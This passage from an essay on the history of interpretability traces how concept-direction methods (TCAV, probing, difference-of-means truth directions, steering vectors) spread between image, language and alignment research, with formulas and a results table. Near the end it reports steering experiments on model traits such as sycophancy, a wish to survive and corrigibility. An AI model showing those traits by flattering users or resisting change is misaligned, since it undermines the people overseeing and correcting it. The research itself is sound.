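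Wattenberg also co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Turner and colleagues name as the source of their hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. They also cite the Othello study as part of a growing consensus that such directions affect what a model writes. They cite neither TCAV nor network dissection, but two works that shaped their thinking share authors with one or both. This overlap doesn't establish that the group inherited a method, but it does mean the group was less isolated from the image research than its reference list suggests.

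Other researchers moved in the same direction. In 2023, Evan Hernandez, first author of MILAN, and Jacob Andreas, who had worked on describing units with logical formulas, published a method for editing a language model's knowledge through its activations. Four of the six papers in the table cite it, including the ones on activation addition and inference-time intervention. Shauli Ravfogel, who co-wrote "Amnesic Probing", worked with Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI on a formula for erasing a concept from activations. Marks and Tegmark thank Belrose for explaining how erasure relates to the difference of means.

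The two fields were not yet clearly separate in 2017, and influence also ran the other way. In the TCAV paper, Kim and colleagues thank Chris Olah, later a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability, for code that draws the patterns a direction responds to. They also thank "Christopher", presumably Olah again, for sharing early work on tracing predictions to meaningful channels. They say they were motivated in part by the work of Nicholas Carlini, who had trained linear classifiers to find concepts that were not among a network's classes, which is the first half of TCAV.

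Acknowledgements are weaker evidence than shared authorship because most don't make clear whether the person thanked suggested the central experiment or only corrected a draft.

### From zebras to chess

Been Kim went on to study concepts in networks that contain knowledge their users lack. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote with Wattenberg and others, examines a network that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The researchers trained linear probes for human chess concepts on different layers and at different stages of training. The probes showed when and where in the network many of these concepts became readable. Zou and colleagues cite the study as evidence that networks develop human concepts without being taught them.

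The probes don't show that AlphaZero uses these concepts to choose moves, and a list of human concepts can't include any that AlphaZero has learned but people don't know.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, again including Kim, looked for the missing concepts by finding vectors that separate the lines of play AlphaZero prefers from worse alternatives. They kept vectors that another network could learn from and that seemed to go beyond what human games contain. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions. All four improved, which is encouraging, but four people are a very small sample, and some of the gain may have come from practice.

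This line of work began with TCAV. Kim and colleagues suggested in its conclusion that concepts from a network with superhuman abilities might help people improve their own. Burns and colleagues had a similar problem in mind, since they wanted to read truths from a model even when people might not be able to check them. Kim's group could test its concepts on expert players, but there is no comparable test for a truth that no person can verify.

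### Finding the same formula again

The best candidate for independent rediscovery is a piece of mathematics. Marks and Tegmark noticed that logistic regression can find a poor direction for truth even when it classifies statements perfectly, because it tilts away from other features whose directions overlap with truth. They recommended the difference of means, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, as the direction. To classify new statements of the same kind, they multiplied it by the inverse of Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations within each class:

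p(x) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x)

Here σ turns the result into a probability. They proved that logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹θ when data is unlimited and the two classes have equal covariance.

Haufe and colleagues published the same relationship for brain recordings ten years earlier. In their example with two units, the concept raises only unit 1, so θ = (1, 0). If the units share some noise and each also has separate noise of the same variance, Σ is proportional to the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its inverse is proportional to the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying this by (1, 0) gives (2, −1), the classifier weights from the neuroimaging example. Haufe and colleagues used the relationship to recover the concept's direction from the weights, and Marks and Tegmark used it in reverse.

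Marks and Tegmark cite neither Haufe and colleagues nor Pahde and colleagues, who had applied the correction to CAVs in 2022. They also explain it by interference between overlapping features, in the language of *Toy Models of Superposition*, whereas Haufe and colleagues explain it by measurement noise. This suggests that Marks and Tegmark arrived at the correction independently. The two groups do share an older source, because the formula is linear discriminant analysis, for which Marks and Tegmark cite a 1936 paper.

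They also tested whether the better direction had more influence on the model. They gave Llama-2 statements about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", and added the truth direction to the activations of false ones. Let D be the probability of answering "TRUE" minus the probability of answering "FALSE", averaged over statements. The size of the effect is:

effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

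Suppose D is −0.6 for false statements, 0.4 for true ones and 0.2 for false ones after the shift. The effect is then 0.8/1.0, or 0.8. An effect of 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. They also ran the test in reverse, subtracting the direction from true statements. These are the results for directions they had learned from statements about cities:

| Model | Source of the direction | Effect on false statements | Effect on true statements |
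|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Llama-2-13B | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Llama-2-70B | Logistic regression | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Llama-2-70B | Difference of means | 0.58 | 0.89 |

The difference of means was far more effective in the smaller model, although both directions classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the larger model, the difference of means had little or no advantage. A large effect doesn't guarantee that the direction represents truth. In the smaller model, a difference of means computed from non-factual text with likely and unlikely endings had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. True statements about Spanish words also tend to be likely text, so the model may have been responding partly to likelihood.

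Other parallels are weaker evidence of influence because the shared idea is simple. Panickssery and colleagues coloured each token of a reply by the cosine similarity between its activations and a steering vector. Activations on phrases such as "I cannot help" aligned with the refusal vector. Kim and colleagues had already used the same measure to sort pictures by their similarity to a CAV. Anyone with a direction and some new activations is likely to compare them this way.

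Burns and colleagues noticed one such parallel themselves. A simpler version of their method takes the main direction of variation among the differences between paired texts. In an appendix, they call this "similar in spirit" to how Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction in word vectors, except that it needs no labels. It is unclear from this remark whether they got the idea from the older paper or recognised the resemblance afterwards.

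### Two steering methods in one year

Turner and colleagues say that inference-time intervention, which is similar to their activation addition, was developed independently. The differences between the methods support this, since activation addition uses no probe and inference-time intervention grew out of probing.

But the teams knew of each other by the time they published. Li and colleagues cite Turner's blog post as previous work on steering vectors, and both teams thank Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, for discussion or comments. The teams were therefore independent only if each had its main idea before learning of the other's, which the papers alone can't confirm.

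If the alignment researchers had copied TCAV, we might expect their work to include some of its more arbitrary choices, such as counting signs, comparing concepts with random examples or running 500 repetitions for a t-test. None of the four methods has these features. They do share with TCAV a linear direction learned from contrasting examples, but the researchers could equally have taken that idea from probes, word vectors or image generators.

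### The charge of reinvention

Stephen Casper (2023), in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, accused interpretability researchers in AI safety of working in isolation and renaming known problems. Casper's examples include work on polysemantic units and superposition, which overlaps with older research on "entangled" representations. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe how a "mechanistic" interpretability community formed alongside an established one in language research, and argue that confusion over the word "mechanistic" reflects the divide between the two. They are mainly concerned with the neglect of language research, and much less with TCAV or network dissection.

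The reference lists only partly support the charge. Neither Burns and colleagues nor Panickssery and colleagues cite any probing research, which fits the charge. Li and colleagues and Marks and Tegmark are exceptions, since they cite a good deal of language research and in some cases worked with people from that field. "Representation Engineering" cites all three older traditions and explicitly distinguishes its approach from mechanistic interpretability. Six papers are also a small sample of a large field, and prominent papers may be better referenced than most.

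Alignment researchers often claimed less novelty than their critics imply. Li and colleagues said they were applying existing techniques, and Turner and colleagues described "activation engineering" as a name that unifies past research. Applying an old technique to a new kind of network can also lead to a discovery. Turner and colleagues were surprised that a language model could still write sensible text with activations from another prompt added to its own, since nobody had trained it to do so. Success with image generators had made this plausible but hadn't shown that it would work in language models.

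By 2022, language researchers knew that a probe could score well by detecting something other than its intended target. Burns and colleagues devised their own check for quirks of a single data set by training their probe on one data set and testing it on others. A probe trained on Amazon reviews was right 71.8% of the time on average across data sets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same data. This check is useful, but it can't exclude a feature that is prominent in every data set, such as a character's opinion, which Farquhar and colleagues raised as a problem a year later. A closer reading of the probing literature might have prompted a test for such features sooner.

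### Would steering have come without safety motives?

Language researchers were changing activations to control text before alignment researchers took up the idea. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) moved a model's activations along the gradient of a classifier for a desired property, such as a positive tone, as the model generated text. Turner and colleagues call the paper an early antecedent, and Li and colleagues trace the idea of perturbing activations to it.

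The connection with concept vectors is close. Suppose a linear classifier reads the same activations a that the method changes, and gives the property a probability p = σ(w·a + b). The gradient of log p with respect to a is then:

(1 − p)w

Every step therefore points along the classifier's weights w, as a CAV does, and the steps shrink as the classifier becomes more confident. The step is 0.8w at p = 0.2 and 0.1w at p = 0.9. The published method is more complicated because it sends the gradient back through parts of the model, which takes repeated forward and backward passes.

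Jason Yosinski, one of its authors, had studied image networks and had co-written a paper with Justin Gilmer, an author of TCAV, on comparing representations. Ideas may also have moved from image research to language research through this connection, without passing through alignment research.

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) came closer still in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, from which Turner and colleagues took the term "steering vector". They froze a language model and used gradient descent to find vectors that made it reproduce chosen sentences almost perfectly. They then added and subtracted such vectors to change the style of a text, for example from negative to positive. They wanted to control what a model writes, a standard goal in natural language processing, and they published at a conference in that field.

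The remaining step was to compute the vector directly from activations, without a separate optimisation for each sentence. Image researchers had done this by 2015, and three groups did it for language models in 2023. One of those groups, Liu, Xing and James Zou, wanted to improve how models learn from examples in a prompt. James Zou had also helped to find the gender direction in word vectors in 2016 and to develop ACE, which clusters pieces of images into concepts. Language models would therefore probably have had steering vectors within a year or two even if nobody had worried about alignment.

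Safety motives had more influence on what researchers looked for. Panickssery and colleagues took most of their test questions from a collection about risks from advanced AI. The traits they steered included a wish to survive, sycophancy, and corrigibility, meaning a willingness to let people change the model. Researchers interested only in controlling style would have had little reason to try sycophancy or corrigibility. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83. On the same kind of test, adding the sycophancy vector had the opposite of the intended effect, slightly lowering the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60.

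Contrast-consistent search is the method most motivated by concern about alignment. Burns and colleagues designed it for cases where people can't supply reliable labels, which the language researchers who had developed probes and steering had little reason to consider. An ordinary probe is more accurate when reliable labels are available.
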